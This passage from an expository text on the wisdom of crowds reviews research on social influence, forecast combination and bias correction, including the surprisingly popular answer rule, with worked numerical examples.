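### A proposed reconciliation

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, argue that these findings conflict because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. They published the final version as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). In their model, everyone's first estimate is an independent draw from the same distribution, which can be biased. Discussion gives one member, chosen at random, extra influence:

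group estimate = ω × (that member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (simple average)

ω (omega) measures how centralised influence is, from 0, where everyone has equal influence, to 1, where the group adopts one person's answer. In a large star network, ω is about one third if members keep averaging their opinions until they agree and everyone gives their own opinion the same weight as each contact's.

Almaatouq and colleagues then ask how likely this estimate is to be closer to the truth than the simple average. If this probability, which they call Ω, is above one half, they classify the group and its question as suited to centralised influence.

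An influential member can help by reducing the effect of an extreme answer. One student in Lorenz and colleagues' study gave answers about a thousand times larger than anyone else's, apparently by confusing metres with kilometres, and the researchers removed those answers. Suppose they had kept them, and that eleven people put the length of the Swiss–Italian border at 300 kilometres and one at 300,000. The group's mean would be 25,275 kilometres, while the true length is 734. If a random member gets ω = 1/3, there is a 92 per cent chance (eleven in twelve) that this person answered 300, in which case the group's estimate falls to 16,950 and is closer to the truth. Otherwise it rises to 116,850.

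The same thing happens to a lesser degree with any distribution that has a long tail of high values. The tail pulls the mean up, so most single draws lie below it. For a lognormal distribution with spread k, the share of draws below the mean is Φ(k/2), which is 64 per cent for the jar of 659 objects and 75 per cent for the jar of 27,852. The influential member will therefore usually pull the group's estimate down, which moves it towards the truth if the mean is too high and further away if the mean is too low. If the distribution is symmetrical, the pull is equally likely to go either way and sometimes overshoots, so centralising usually makes the group's estimate worse.

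### What the reanalysis found

To test the prediction, Almaatouq and colleagues pooled four published experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and the two by Becker's team. In these experiments, 2,885 people in 99 groups worked on 54 estimation tasks and produced 687 group estimates. For each task, the researchers fitted a normal and a lognormal curve to the first estimates and calculated an index, R, that runs from 0 if the normal curve clearly fits better to 1 if the lognormal curve does. For most tasks, the estimates looked more lognormal than normal.

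Groups were more likely to improve after their members saw each other's answers on tasks with a high R. The coefficients in the 2020 preprint imply a 32 per cent chance of improvement at R = 0.4 and a 71 per cent chance at R = 0.7. Groups that exchanged answers had larger errors than groups that did not when R was below 0.5, and smaller errors when it was above 0.5.

This is evidence that the effect of discussion depends on the question and can be partly predicted from the shape of the first answers. An organiser can calculate R without knowing the truth, but R, like skew, does not show which side of the truth the mean is on. R works as a predictor because, for the positive quantities in these experiments, a long high tail often comes with a mean that is too high. If a long-tailed crowd has a mean that is too low, the model predicts that centralised influence will usually do harm.

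The reanalysis also treats all social influence as centralising. Everyone has equal weight before the exchange, so Almaatouq and colleagues assume that talking can only make influence less equal, for example by favouring talkative or stubborn people. They use this assumption to compare open discussion, which loud voices can dominate, with the Delphi method, in which a mediator passes estimates between members. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why discussion sometimes does better than an exchange of numbers and sometimes does worse. Groups with equal influence should improve reliably, while groups with a central person should improve only if that person pulls the average towards the truth.

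### Being closer more often and being closer on average

A high chance of being closer does not mean that centralised groups have smaller errors on average. Write V for the variance of the first estimates. The influential member's estimate has a total weight of ω + (1 − ω)/n, and everyone else's has (1 − ω)/n. Since all the estimates come from one distribution, changing the weights does not move the expected value of the group's answer, so its squared bias stays at b̄². The variance is V times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to 1/n + ω²(1 − 1/n). Therefore

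expected squared error = b̄² + V/n + ω²(1 − 1/n) × V

The last term is positive whenever ω is above zero. If V is finite, centralising influence on a random member always raises the expected squared error, however biased or skewed the crowd is.

The next table compares the two measures for very large crowds in which one random member gets ω = 1/3. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. The jar figures use the lognormal curves that Kao and colleagues fitted.

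| Crowd | Chance that centralising brings the estimate closer | Typical error of the simple average | Typical error after centralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-and-three crowd (truth 100) | 36% | 4 | 8.4 |
| Jar of 659 objects | 47% | 76 | 222 |
| Jar of 27,852 objects | 75% | 7,700 | 27,600 |

For the fullest jar, centralised influence gives the more accurate estimate three times out of four, yet it more than triples the typical error. The mean guess is about 35,500. If the influential member, who has a third of the influence, gives the median answer of 14,500, the group's estimate drops to about 28,500, which is almost exactly right. But one person in twenty guesses above 131,000, and if the influential member is one of them, the group's estimate rises above 67,000.

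The result holds for squared error and any other convex penalty, including plain distance from the truth. If every member took a turn as the influential one, the average of the group estimates would equal the simple average, because each member's estimate would receive the extra weight once. By Jensen's inequality, the simple average therefore has an expected penalty no greater than the centralised estimate's. For the fullest jar, the mean distance from the truth rises from about 7,700 objects with the simple average to about 9,700 with the centralised estimate.

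Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that the simple average has the smallest expected squared error in their class of estimates, but that a centralised estimate can still "often" be closer to the truth. They say the right measure depends on the application. Counting how often an estimate is closer makes sense in a contest where only the closest answer earns a prize. For somebody ordering supplies or setting a budget, the rare huge miss may matter more than many small improvements. An organiser who already has the separate guesses can also limit a long tail in other ways, such as taking the median or correcting for the known bias.

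In the reanalysis, groups that exchanged answers on the lognormal-looking tasks improved more often and also had smaller absolute errors. Giving extra weight to a random member cannot reduce absolute error on average, because absolute error is convex. Either the 687 estimates happened to include few very large errors, or influence in the real groups was not random. The second explanation seems likelier, because Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors revise more. If people who make wild guesses abandon them after seeing everyone else's, the tail shrinks and the mean improves. Almaatouq and colleagues leave to future research the case in which accurate people hold more influential positions, which they expect to strengthen the benefits or harms of centralisation.

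### Showing people answers that offset the lean

If people move partway towards the answers they see, an organiser can influence their estimates by choosing which answers to show them. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, tried this with 216 students in 18 groups of twelve. The students answered 36 questions about large quantities, some on general knowledge and some on the number of objects in a picture. After giving a first answer, each student saw between one and eleven answers from the rest of the group and could revise their own.

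Jayles and colleagues chose these answers in three ways. In one condition they picked them at random, and in another they picked the ones closest to the group's median. In the third they aimed above the median, because people usually underestimate large quantities. In an earlier set of 98 questions, the logarithm of the median guess had been about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so they divided the logarithm of each group's median by 0.9 and showed the answers closest to the resulting target. If a group's median was 10,000, the target was about 27,800. A student who started at 10,000 and gave the target a third of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, would move to about 14,100.

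All three conditions made individual students more accurate. The group's median improved slightly when students saw random or central answers, and substantially more when they saw the shifted ones. The slight improvement occurred because students gave more weight to answers above their own than to answers below, which partly offset the underestimation. Jayles and colleagues caution that this asymmetry may be specific to their kind of question. Students also followed the answers they saw more closely when those answers agreed with each other, so selecting similar answers increased their influence.

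The organiser needs to know only how far people usually fall short on questions of this kind, not the answer itself. The organiser could use the same knowledge to correct the guesses directly, and when Jayles and colleagues did this, the group's median improved by a similar amount. But individual answers got worse under direct correction and much better when people saw the shifted answers. Dividing the logarithm of every guess by 0.9 spreads the guesses out as it shifts their centre, whereas showing people a common target draws their answers together. Involving the members again is therefore worthwhile mainly when the organiser wants them to hold more accurate beliefs themselves, since direct correction gives a similarly good group estimate.

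The shift does harm if the organiser is wrong about which way the group leans. People overestimate the size of small minorities, for example, so showing them answers from above the median would make their errors worse. Jayles and colleagues suggest aiming below the median in such cases. The students did not know that the researchers had selected the answers they saw. Someone could deliberately use the same technique to move a group away from the truth.

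### Copying others when most people avoid a good risk

In all these experiments, people exchange opinions about a fixed quantity without receiving new evidence. In many real situations, other people's behaviour also affects what a person tries next, and so what they learn. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) studied a case in which most members of a group lean the wrong way because of how they gather evidence, in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention*.

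Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe one always pays 1. The risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly a third of its payoffs are below 1. Someone who gets a poor payoff early may conclude that the risky option is bad and stop choosing it, so they never collect the evidence that would change their mind. A person who overrates the risky option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake. Because people correct overestimates of the risky option but not underestimates, many end up avoiding an option that would serve them better. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect.

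Toyokawa and Gaissmaier model the learner with a standard rule. After each choice, the estimated value of the chosen option becomes

new estimate = (1 − α) × (old estimate) + α × (payoff)

where α is the learning rate. A second number, β, measures how strongly the learner favours whichever option currently looks better. In this example, a lone learner comes to prefer the safe option in the long run if α(β + 1) is above 2, meaning that the learner reacts strongly to recent payoffs, rarely explores, or both.

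The learners could then see what others in their group chose, but not what they earned. Each learner's chance of picking an option became a weighted average of their own inclination and the option's popularity. In the simulations, copying often reduced the bias, even when most of the group avoided the risky option. Suppose a discouraged learner would choose the risky option only 5 per cent of the time, while 30 per cent of the group is choosing it. If the learner gives popularity a weight of one quarter, the chance rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 30, or about 11 per cent. It rises because the group, though it mostly prefers the safe option, does so less strongly than this learner.

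Since the risky option is better, the new payoffs from that extra sampling change some discouraged people's minds. The risky option becomes more popular, which encourages others to try it again. Once a majority choose it, copying leads more people to choose it.

The benefit can disappear if people copy in a way that exaggerates the majority's preference. In the example, the risky option has a 30 per cent share of the group and the other option has 70 per cent. Raising both shares to the fourth power and rescaling them reduces the risky option's share to 3 per cent, so copying now lowers the learner's chance of choosing it to about 4.6 per cent. With copying this strong, a group can settle on either option depending on where it started.

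Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the idea online with 585 people, 185 playing alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. In three versions of the game the risky option was better on average, and in a fourth it was worse. In all four, group members who relied more on others' choices took more risks. Simulations using learning habits estimated from the participants also predicted that people in groups would take more risks than people playing alone.

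The groups remained biased, however. Most people still avoided the risky option when it was the better choice, partly because they gave others' choices a weight of only about 10 per cent. Most also learned slowly enough that they were not very prone to the hot stove effect, which left copying little to correct. In the game where the risky option was worse, copying slightly increased harmful risk-taking. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier consider this harm small because risk and reward often go together in the real world, but someone choosing between particular options cannot rely on that.

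## Can past errors be used to remove the bias?

When people forecast things whose outcomes become known, their past errors are evidence of which way the group leans, whereas exchanging opinions adds no such evidence. Laan and colleagues describe an experiment by Whalen and Yeung, who asked a crowd to predict how much money various films would earn. The crowd's averages were too low for all the films, and the shortfall seemed larger for the more successful ones. Whalen and Yeung then raised the averages to correct for this pattern, which made the averages considerably more accurate, even for films they had not used to measure the pattern.

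The correction worked because the same error recurred from film to film. For more than fifty years, economists have studied how to use past errors to combine forecasts, but many of their formulas assume there is no recurring error.

### Weights for unbiased forecasts

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger compared two statistical forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. One forecast had a mean squared error of 196 and the other 188, while their simple average had 150. Bates and Granger then asked which weights would be best. Suppose the errors of the two forecasts have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

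w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c

It is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, give the version for any number of forecasts:

w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

Here Σ is the matrix of average products of the forecasters' errors, and ι is a column of ones. The denominator makes the weights sum to one.

The derivation assumes that each forecast is right on average, so any weights that sum to one keep the combination right on average too. If every forecast shared the same bias, that bias would remain whatever the weights.

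If members lean in different directions, the result depends on how the analyst measures their errors. In the running example, all ten members have the same variance around their own means, so a Σ built from those variances gives equal weights and leaves the crowd's centre at 96. A Σ built from raw errors includes the biases, which makes the seven low-leaning members look partly redundant. Their combined weight falls from 70 to 56 per cent, the crowd's centre rises to 98.7, and the expected squared error drops from 56 to 45. If the analyst knows Σ exactly, each camp's share of the weight approaches one half as the crowd grows, and the bias disappears.

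### An intercept that absorbs the bias

Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that an analyst can estimate the weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, set out the three versions, where y is the outcome and f_i is member i's forecast:

- y = w₀ + Σ w_i f_i + error
- y = Σ w_i f_i + error
- y = Σ w_i f_i + error, with the weights summing to one

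The version whose weights must sum to one relies on unbiased forecasts, as Bates and Granger did. The version with the intercept w₀ does not. Averaging both sides over many rounds gives

w₀ = μ_y − Σ w_i μ_i

where μ_y is the average outcome and μ_i is member i's average forecast. The intercept therefore equals whatever average gap the weighted forecasts leave. If the members of the seven-and-three crowd have equal weights and the outcomes average 100, the intercept is 4. The method assumes that the gap will be the same next time.

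The intercept is one more number to estimate from limited data. *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* (Clemen, 1986), a reply to Granger and Ramanathan, argued that restricting the regression can improve predictions, and found that doing so slightly improved forecasts of gross national product.

Capistrán and Timmermann's simulations show that estimating free weights can add a lot of error. With 20 equally good, unbiased forecasters and 50 past rounds, the regression with an intercept had a mean squared error 79 per cent higher than that of the simple average. With four forecasters and 200 rounds, its error was only 2 per cent higher. When half of the simulated forecasters were biased, the regression with an intercept beat the two regressions without one.

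### Subtracting the average past error

An analyst can also keep the equal weights and estimate only the bias. Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, call the result the bias-corrected average forecast. If f̄_t is the crowd's simple average in round t, the forecast after T past rounds is

f̄_(T+1) − (1/T) Σ (f̄_t − y_t)

Issler and Lima show that, in the limit, this forecast is as accurate as the best possible forecast from the available information. In an earlier version of the paper, they specify that both the number of forecasts and the number of past rounds must be large. Many forecasts average out the members' separate noise, and many rounds reveal the bias, provided it is constant. They also offer a test of whether the average bias is zero, so that an analyst can tell when no correction is needed.

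A short calculation shows how many rounds are enough. Suppose the crowd's error in round t is b̄ + u_t, where u_t is independent from round to round and has mean zero and standard deviation τ. Without correction, the expected squared error is b̄² + τ². Subtracting the average of T past errors removes b̄ but brings in the average of the past u_t, whose variance is τ²/T. The expected squared error is then τ² + τ²/T, so the correction helps on average when

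b̄² > τ²/T

With b̄ = −4 and τ = 10, T must exceed 100/16, or 6.25, so the correction starts to help after seven rounds. The analyst could also subtract only half of the average past error, which leaves a quarter of the squared bias but adds only a quarter of the squared estimation error.

| Past rounds | No correction | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 200 | 129 |
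| 3 | 116 | 133.3 | 112.3 |
| 7 | 116 | 114.3 | 107.6 |
| 25 | 116 | 104 | 105 |
| 100 | 116 | 101 | 104.3 |

Correcting for half of the average past error starts to improve the forecast after three rounds, and correcting for all of it works better only after 19. Even after seven rounds, the average past error has the wrong sign about one time in seven, and correcting for it then moves the forecast further from the truth on average.

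The number of past rounds needed depends largely on τ. If 1,000 members have independent noise of 20, τ is 0.63 and one past round is enough. In practice τ is much larger, because members fail to foresee the same events. If the shared error has no lasting direction, as with the polling errors that averaged close to zero over hundreds of races, b̄² is tiny and the correction may never remove more error than it adds.

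Subtracting a constant doesn't suit a bias that grows with the quantity, as it did for the films and the jars. Capistrán and Timmermann therefore add a slope:

corrected forecast = α + β × (simple average)

They estimate α and β by regressing outcomes on past averages. The method is the best possible one if members differ only in their biases, because α absorbs the average bias however unequal the individual ones are. The slope also allows for noise that the average has not removed. If the forecasts are a common signal with variance σ_F² plus independent noise with variance σ_ε², and the outcome is the same signal plus an unpredictable part, the best slope for N members is

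β = Nσ_F² / (σ_ε² + Nσ_F²)

With four members and equal variances, the slope is 0.8. Averaged forecasts can also need a slope above one, for example when well-calibrated members hold different evidence. Regression can estimate the slope in either case.

In Capistrán and Timmermann's simulations, this two-number correction was the best method overall. It did worse than the simple average, by up to 5 per cent, only when the simple average was already ideal. They then applied it to 14 variables from the Philadelphia survey, using the correction only when it fit past data well enough to justify the two extra numbers. It beat the simple average for about half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment, while the regressions with separate weights for each forecaster did worse than the simple average for every variable. The correction tended to help where the survey average was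 significantly biased.

### When the bias changes

A correction learned from past errors adds a new error if the bias changes. Suppose an analyst has learned to add 4 to the crowd's average, and the bias then changes from −4 to +4. The corrected forecast is 8 too high, and its squared bias is 64, compared with 16 for the uncorrected average. The correction can also hurt when the bias keeps its sign. If the bias shrinks from −4 to −1, the corrected forecast is 3 too high instead of 1 too low. Once the bias falls below half its old size, the uncorrected average is more accurate.

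Bates and Granger's combined forecast for the 1953 airline data was about 20 too low in March and April and too high in every month from May to December. Subtracting the average of all errors since December 1952 would have raised the mean squared error from 150 to 169, because the large spring errors would have kept pushing up later forecasts that were already too high.

Liu and Vasnev use the most recent error instead of the whole record:

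corrected forecast = f̄_(t+1) + 0.5 × (y_t − f̄_t)

This lowers the mean squared error of the airline forecasts from 150 to 103, a larger gain than Bates and Granger got from combining the two forecasts in the first place. It works when errors persist from one round to the next. If successive errors have correlation ρ and average zero, adding a fraction g of the last error multiplies the mean squared error by

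1 − 2gρ + g²

When g is one half, the correction helps only if ρ is above 0.25. In the airline example ρ was about 0.54, so the formula predicts a cut of 29 per cent, close to the actual 31 per cent. In the running example with τ = 10, a constant bias of −4 makes successive errors only weakly related, so the correction would raise the expected squared error from 116 to 129 (first row of the table).

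Liu and Vasnev also tested the method on the Philadelphia survey. Outside 2020 to 2022, adding half of the last error to the next forecast cut the root mean squared error of next-quarter forecasts by 14 per cent for unemployment and 15 per cent for both output and industrial production, but did not reduce it for consumer prices. With the pandemic years included, the correction made the unemployment forecasts 16 per cent worse, because it added half of each enormous error to the next forecast. For forecasts four quarters ahead, even the best fraction cut errors by only 1 to 3 per cent outside the pandemic.

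These gains overstate what an analyst could have achieved at the time. The correction uses the error for the current quarter, but the economists answer the survey before the government publishes that quarter's figures. When Liu and Vasnev used only figures already published, the best correction improved unemployment forecasts by 1 per cent and the other three hardly at all. When they used the economists' estimate of the current quarter in place of the unpublished figure, unemployment forecasts improved by 5 per cent, but the others improved by almost nothing over the full period.

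Estimating the size of the correction from data does not protect against a change in how persistent the errors are. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasters whose errors were persistent for 60 rounds and then mostly stopped persisting. After the change, adding half of the last error raised the mean squared error by 11 per cent. Adding a fraction estimated from the full record raised it by 21 per cent, because most of that record still came from before the change.

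### When the members change

A crowd's bias can change when its membership changes, even if each person's bias stays the same. Suppose an analyst has learned to add 4 to the average of the seven-and-three crowd. Two low-leaning members then leave and two high-leaning ones join. The crowd is now centred on the true value, 100, but the correction moves its average to 104. Correcting each member for their own past errors would avoid this problem, but it can't be done for newcomers who have no record of past errors.

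Turnover is common in surveys of economists. Capistrán and Timmermann estimated that even a frequent participant in the Philadelphia survey who answers one quarter has only an 84 per cent chance of answering the next. Someone who has just missed a quarter has a 41 per cent chance of answering the next. Analysts cannot estimate how two people's errors are related if the two rarely answer the same surveys. In simulations with this pattern of absences, the regression methods lacked a usable set of records in about a third of periods, so equal weights were used instead.

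Correcting the simple average requires only that average's past errors, so it works better. The average's bias would drift steadily if inaccurate forecasters tended to drop out, but Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that they do.

### Why the simple average is hard to beat

Simple averages of forecasts often beat weighted averages designed to be better, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In a literature review, *Combining forecasts* (1989), Clemen reported that simple methods often work reasonably well relative to complex ones. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann found in *Forecast Combinations* (2010) that the simple average of survey forecasts beat the best statistical models for most economic variables and horizons.

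Much of the explanation is that there are so many quantities to estimate. With about 35 participants in the Philadelphia survey, Σ has 630 different entries. The survey has run for only about 230 quarters, and few people take part in most of them. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that estimates of Σ are unstable without large data sets, especially when forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are.

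Suppose, for example, that two forecasters' errors have variances of 100 and 110 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 74 and 26 per cent, which give a combined variance of 98.5. Equal weights give 99.7, so knowing the best weights exactly would reduce the variance by about 1 per cent. With 40 past rounds, the worse forecaster looks better by chance about one time in four. If the analyst then swaps the two weights, the variance rises to 103.2, and this increase over equal weights is about three times the possible reduction.

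Recent work suggests that the potential gain from weighting forecasts optimally, rather than equally, is typically small. *From Many Models, One* (2025) reports a result by Elliott and Liao that, for realistic patterns of errors, optimal weights can offer little over equal ones even without estimation error. However, Elliott and Liao assume unbiased forecasts, and the possible gain is larger if the simple average has a lasting bias.

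A 2010 summary in the European Central Bank's *Research Bulletin* compares several ways of combining forecasts from the bank's survey of forecasters, covering the 19 quarters from early 2004 to the third quarter of 2008. For economic growth, the alternatives were only slightly better than the simple average, and relying on the most accurate recent forecaster made one-year-ahead forecasts notably worse. For inflation, the gains were larger, partly because the simple average had consistently been too low. Giving more weight to forecasters who expected higher inflation reduced this bias.

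The bulletin described the inflation gains as robust. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) were more cautious in *Combining expert forecasts*, the published version of the research behind it. Few methods beat the simple average for growth or unemployment, though more did for inflation. Because the best of many methods will look good by luck alone, the researchers applied a test that allows for the number tried, and they warned against assuming that any improvements would last. Nineteen quarters is less than five years, so a run of inflation forecasts that were too low could reflect a lasting habit among forecasters or one prolonged surprise.

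Estimated weights can beat equal weights when there are few forecasts to combine. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combines seasonal and shorter-range weather forecasts to predict the first hard freeze of the season, and equal weights did worse than most of the other methods. *The Simulacrum* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by training a neural network on simulated series that mix two standard statistical models in known proportions. More series can always be simulated, but what the network learns about weights is useful only if real forecasts err in the same way as the simulated ones.

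### Choosing members by their record

An organiser can keep only the members with the best records instead of estimating a weight for everyone. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick ranked judges by past accuracy in 90 data sets and averaged the estimates of the top five. According to Laan and colleagues, these select crowds systematically beat both the whole crowd and the single best judge. Averaging five people cancels much of the noise, and one wrong pick among them does less damage than choosing the wrong single expert.

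Choosing members by their past accuracy can remove a bias that subtracting the crowd's average past error can't. Suppose 80 members of a crowd of 100 read the same newspaper, which pushes their answers 10 points too high on some questions and 10 too low on others. Each member's answers also contain independent noise, with a standard deviation of 20 for readers and 10 for the other 20 members. The whole crowd's average has an expected squared error of about 67, nearly all of it due to the newspaper, but its average past error is close to zero because the high and low errors cancel. Individually, non-readers have an expected squared error of 100, against 500 for readers, and a record of 20 questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. The average of five non-readers has an expected squared error of 20.

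Selecting the best members fails if everyone reads the same newspaper, because the five best then have the same bias as the rest, and their average has more noise than the whole crowd's. Any weighted average with positive weights lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so it can't remove an error that puts all the forecasts on the same side of the truth. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, restrict their weights for the European survey in this way, which keeps the weights stable but keeps the combined forecast within that range. Negative weights can move it outside. If one group is always 10 too low and another always 5 too low, a weight of −1 on the first and 2 on the second gives an unbiased result.

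Ranking members by accuracy ignores the direction of their errors, as Eger's trust rule does. In the seven-and-three crowd, every member has the same expected squared error, 500, so the five with the best records are in effect a random draw from the two camps. Their average has an expected squared error of about 113, compared with 16.4 for the average of 1,000 members.

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, David Budescu and Eva Chen score each judge by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without that judge, and give weight only to those who improve it. With 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 current events, this weighting was more accurate than both equal weights and weights based on the judges' own accuracy. They found a similar result for the European Central Bank's forecasters.

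This score does reflect the direction of a member's lean. Removing a high-leaning member from the seven-and-three crowd of ten raises its expected squared error from 56 to 75, while removing a low-leaning one lowers it slightly, to 55.6. But a member's contribution depends on who else is in the crowd. An organiser who kept only the positive contributors would be left with the three high-leaning members, whose average has an error of 233. Budescu and Chen's method succeeded in practice because it found judges who consistently did better than the crowd, not merely judges who offset its lean.

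Selecting the best performers therefore helps only if their skill lasts. Mellers and colleagues (2015) found lasting skill in the forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters. The organisers put each year's best performers into elite teams, which stayed accurate two years running, across hundreds of questions. Some of that accuracy may have come from working with other strong forecasters and not from the selection. Laan and colleagues also cite a study of nearly 100,000 online fantasy football players, in which groups of 10 to 100 top performers clearly beat larger crowds. They add that averaging everyone works as well or better when members are about equally skilled.

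## Can the bias be corrected from the answers alone?

Many questions have no record of past outcomes to learn from. For example, a panel judging whether a painting is a forgery may never have judged a similar one whose origin was later established. The organiser then has only the panel's answers.

If every member shares the same bias b, even an infinite crowd reveals only the sum θ + b. An average of 96 fits a truth of 100 with a bias of −4 as well as it fits a truth of 90 with a bias of +6.

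### What an infinite crowd leaves unknown

To separate the truth from the bias, the organiser needs some outside idea of how large each is likely to be. Suppose the organiser expects the truth to be near m, with variance v_θ, and the bias to be near zero, with variance v_b. Suppose too that both follow bell curves and are independent. An infinite crowd reveals S = θ + b, which has variance v_θ + v_b and covariance v_θ with the truth. The best estimate of the truth is therefore

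m + (v_θ / (v_θ + v_b)) × (S − m)

and the variance that remains is

v_θ − v_θ² / (v_θ + v_b) = v_θ v_b / (v_θ + v_b)

With variances of 400 for the truth and 25 for the bias, the remaining variance is 23.5, a standard deviation of about 4.9. An organiser who expected 80 and sees the average of an infinite crowd settle on 96 would estimate 95.1, with a 95 per cent range from about 86 to 105. More answers would not narrow that range. Sixteen unbiased members, each with a noise standard deviation of 20, would leave the organiser just as uncertain.

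Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, analyses the same problem for someone who follows a news source of unknown slant. The same mathematics applies because a long run of reports from one slanted source resembles many answers from a crowd with a shared bias. Suen proves that the follower eventually learns the sum of truth and bias but not the two separately. If the follower sees no link between truth and bias, the remaining variance is the one given above.

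People who disagree about the bias can therefore disagree about the truth forever. If one organiser expects the crowd to be 4 too low and another expects it to be 4 too high, their estimates in the example are 98.8 and 91.3. Extra evidence can also lead someone away from the truth. Suppose the truth is 100 and the crowd is 10 too low. An organiser who starts with an estimate of 98 and expects no bias will end up at 90.5.

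Some of Suen's learners revise their opinions in the opposite direction to the news. For example, if someone suspects strongly enough that a channel exaggerates most about the vaccines that work worst, a better-than-expected report lowers their opinion of the vaccine.

### Stated probabilities have the same problem

For yes-or-no questions, asking people how sure they are may not solve the problem either. In *Identifiable information structures*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2020) consider people who each receive evidence independently and state a probability. Someone who doesn't know what evidence people could have received can work out the answer from the distribution of these probabilities only for some kinds of evidence, which the paper characterises. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) summarise this line of work as showing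 that, without strong assumptions about the evidence, even infinitely many stated probabilities don't reveal the answer.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use two statements as an example: that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (false; it is Harrisburg) and that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (true). In their model, everyone starts from common knowledge, receives one private piece of evidence and updates their beliefs by the laws of probability.

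| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Chance of "yes" from common knowledge alone | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would vote yes if "yes" were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if "no" were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Share who actually vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |

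The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, with an average probability of exactly 50 per cent given to "yes", so no formula that uses only votes and confidences can get both questions right. Prelec and colleagues prove the general result by showing how to build, for any set of stated probabilities and any answer, a model of the evidence in which that answer is correct and people state those probabilities.

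### The surprisingly popular answer

The two questions differ in how people expect others to vote. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each person to answer the question and to predict the percentage of people who will vote yes. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

A member of the Philadelphia crowd doesn't know whether the yes share will be 95 or 67 per cent, so the best prediction is an average of the two, weighted by the member's beliefs. A yes voter, who is 67 per cent sure, predicts 0.67 × 95 + 0.33 × 67, or 86 per cent. A no voter predicts 71 per cent. The average prediction is 81 per cent, but only 67 per cent vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular. For Columbia, the same calculation gives an average prediction of 42 per cent, but 67 per cent vote yes, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

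The proof for two answers is short. Call the correct answer A and the other one B. By Bayes' rule,

P(vote A | A correct) / P(vote A | B correct) = [P(A | vote A) / P(B | vote A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

People vote for A if their probability for it is above some cutoff, so A voters believe in A more than the average member does. The average belief equals the probability that common knowledge gives to A, so by Bayes' rule A gets more votes when it is correct than when B is correct. Every prediction of A's vote share lies between those two shares, so when A is correct, its actual vote exceeds the average prediction.

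This argument requires a large crowd whose members' evidence is independent given the correct answer. Members must also share the same starting beliefs and know how the vote would split if either answer were correct. The rule still works if people predict the vote only for the answer they think likelier, but people who find the prediction too hard and say 50 per cent move the result towards the majority's answer.

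Other departures from the proof's assumptions make the rule pick the wrong answer. Suppose 20 per cent of a crowd have picked up a false rumour that South Carolina moved its capital. Asked whether Columbia is the capital, they vote no, and because they think they know something others don't, they predict that 90 per cent will vote yes. The other 80 per cent have never heard the rumour, vote yes and predict 95 per cent. The average prediction is 94 per cent and the actual share is 80, so the rule picks "no", which is wrong. It fails because a confident minority with a false belief gives the same votes and predictions as a well-informed one. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how common such a mistake is when the answer is yes.

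Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers. They asked three groups whether each American state's largest city was its capital, and asked 39 people recruited online 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students judged whether 90 artworks were worth more than $30,000. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21 per cent less often than the majority. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it was wrong 36 per cent less often than the majority and 24 per cent less often than a confidence-weighted vote.

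The rule removed 48 per cent of the majority's errors on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. It worked well on capitals because people who knew only that a city was famous would all err towards yes, and people who knew better could see why others would make that mistake. On general knowledge, people had little idea how others would answer, with 81 per cent of the average predictions between 40 and 60 per cent, so the rule rarely overturned a majority.

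The surprisingly popular rule corrected a collective bias in judgements of art prices. Most artworks are cheap, and each judge sensibly allowed for that when faced with an unfamiliar one. The average professional had about a 30 per cent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10 per cent of the time, because majority voting counted the same background fact once per judge. The judges expected few votes for "expensive", so the rule needed only about 25 per cent of the votes to choose it.

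Meta-predictions also let people cheat. Someone who wants an option to win can predict few votes for it, which makes its actual votes look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out more common than predicted, so that honest answers earn the most on average.

### Pivoting away from what everyone has seen

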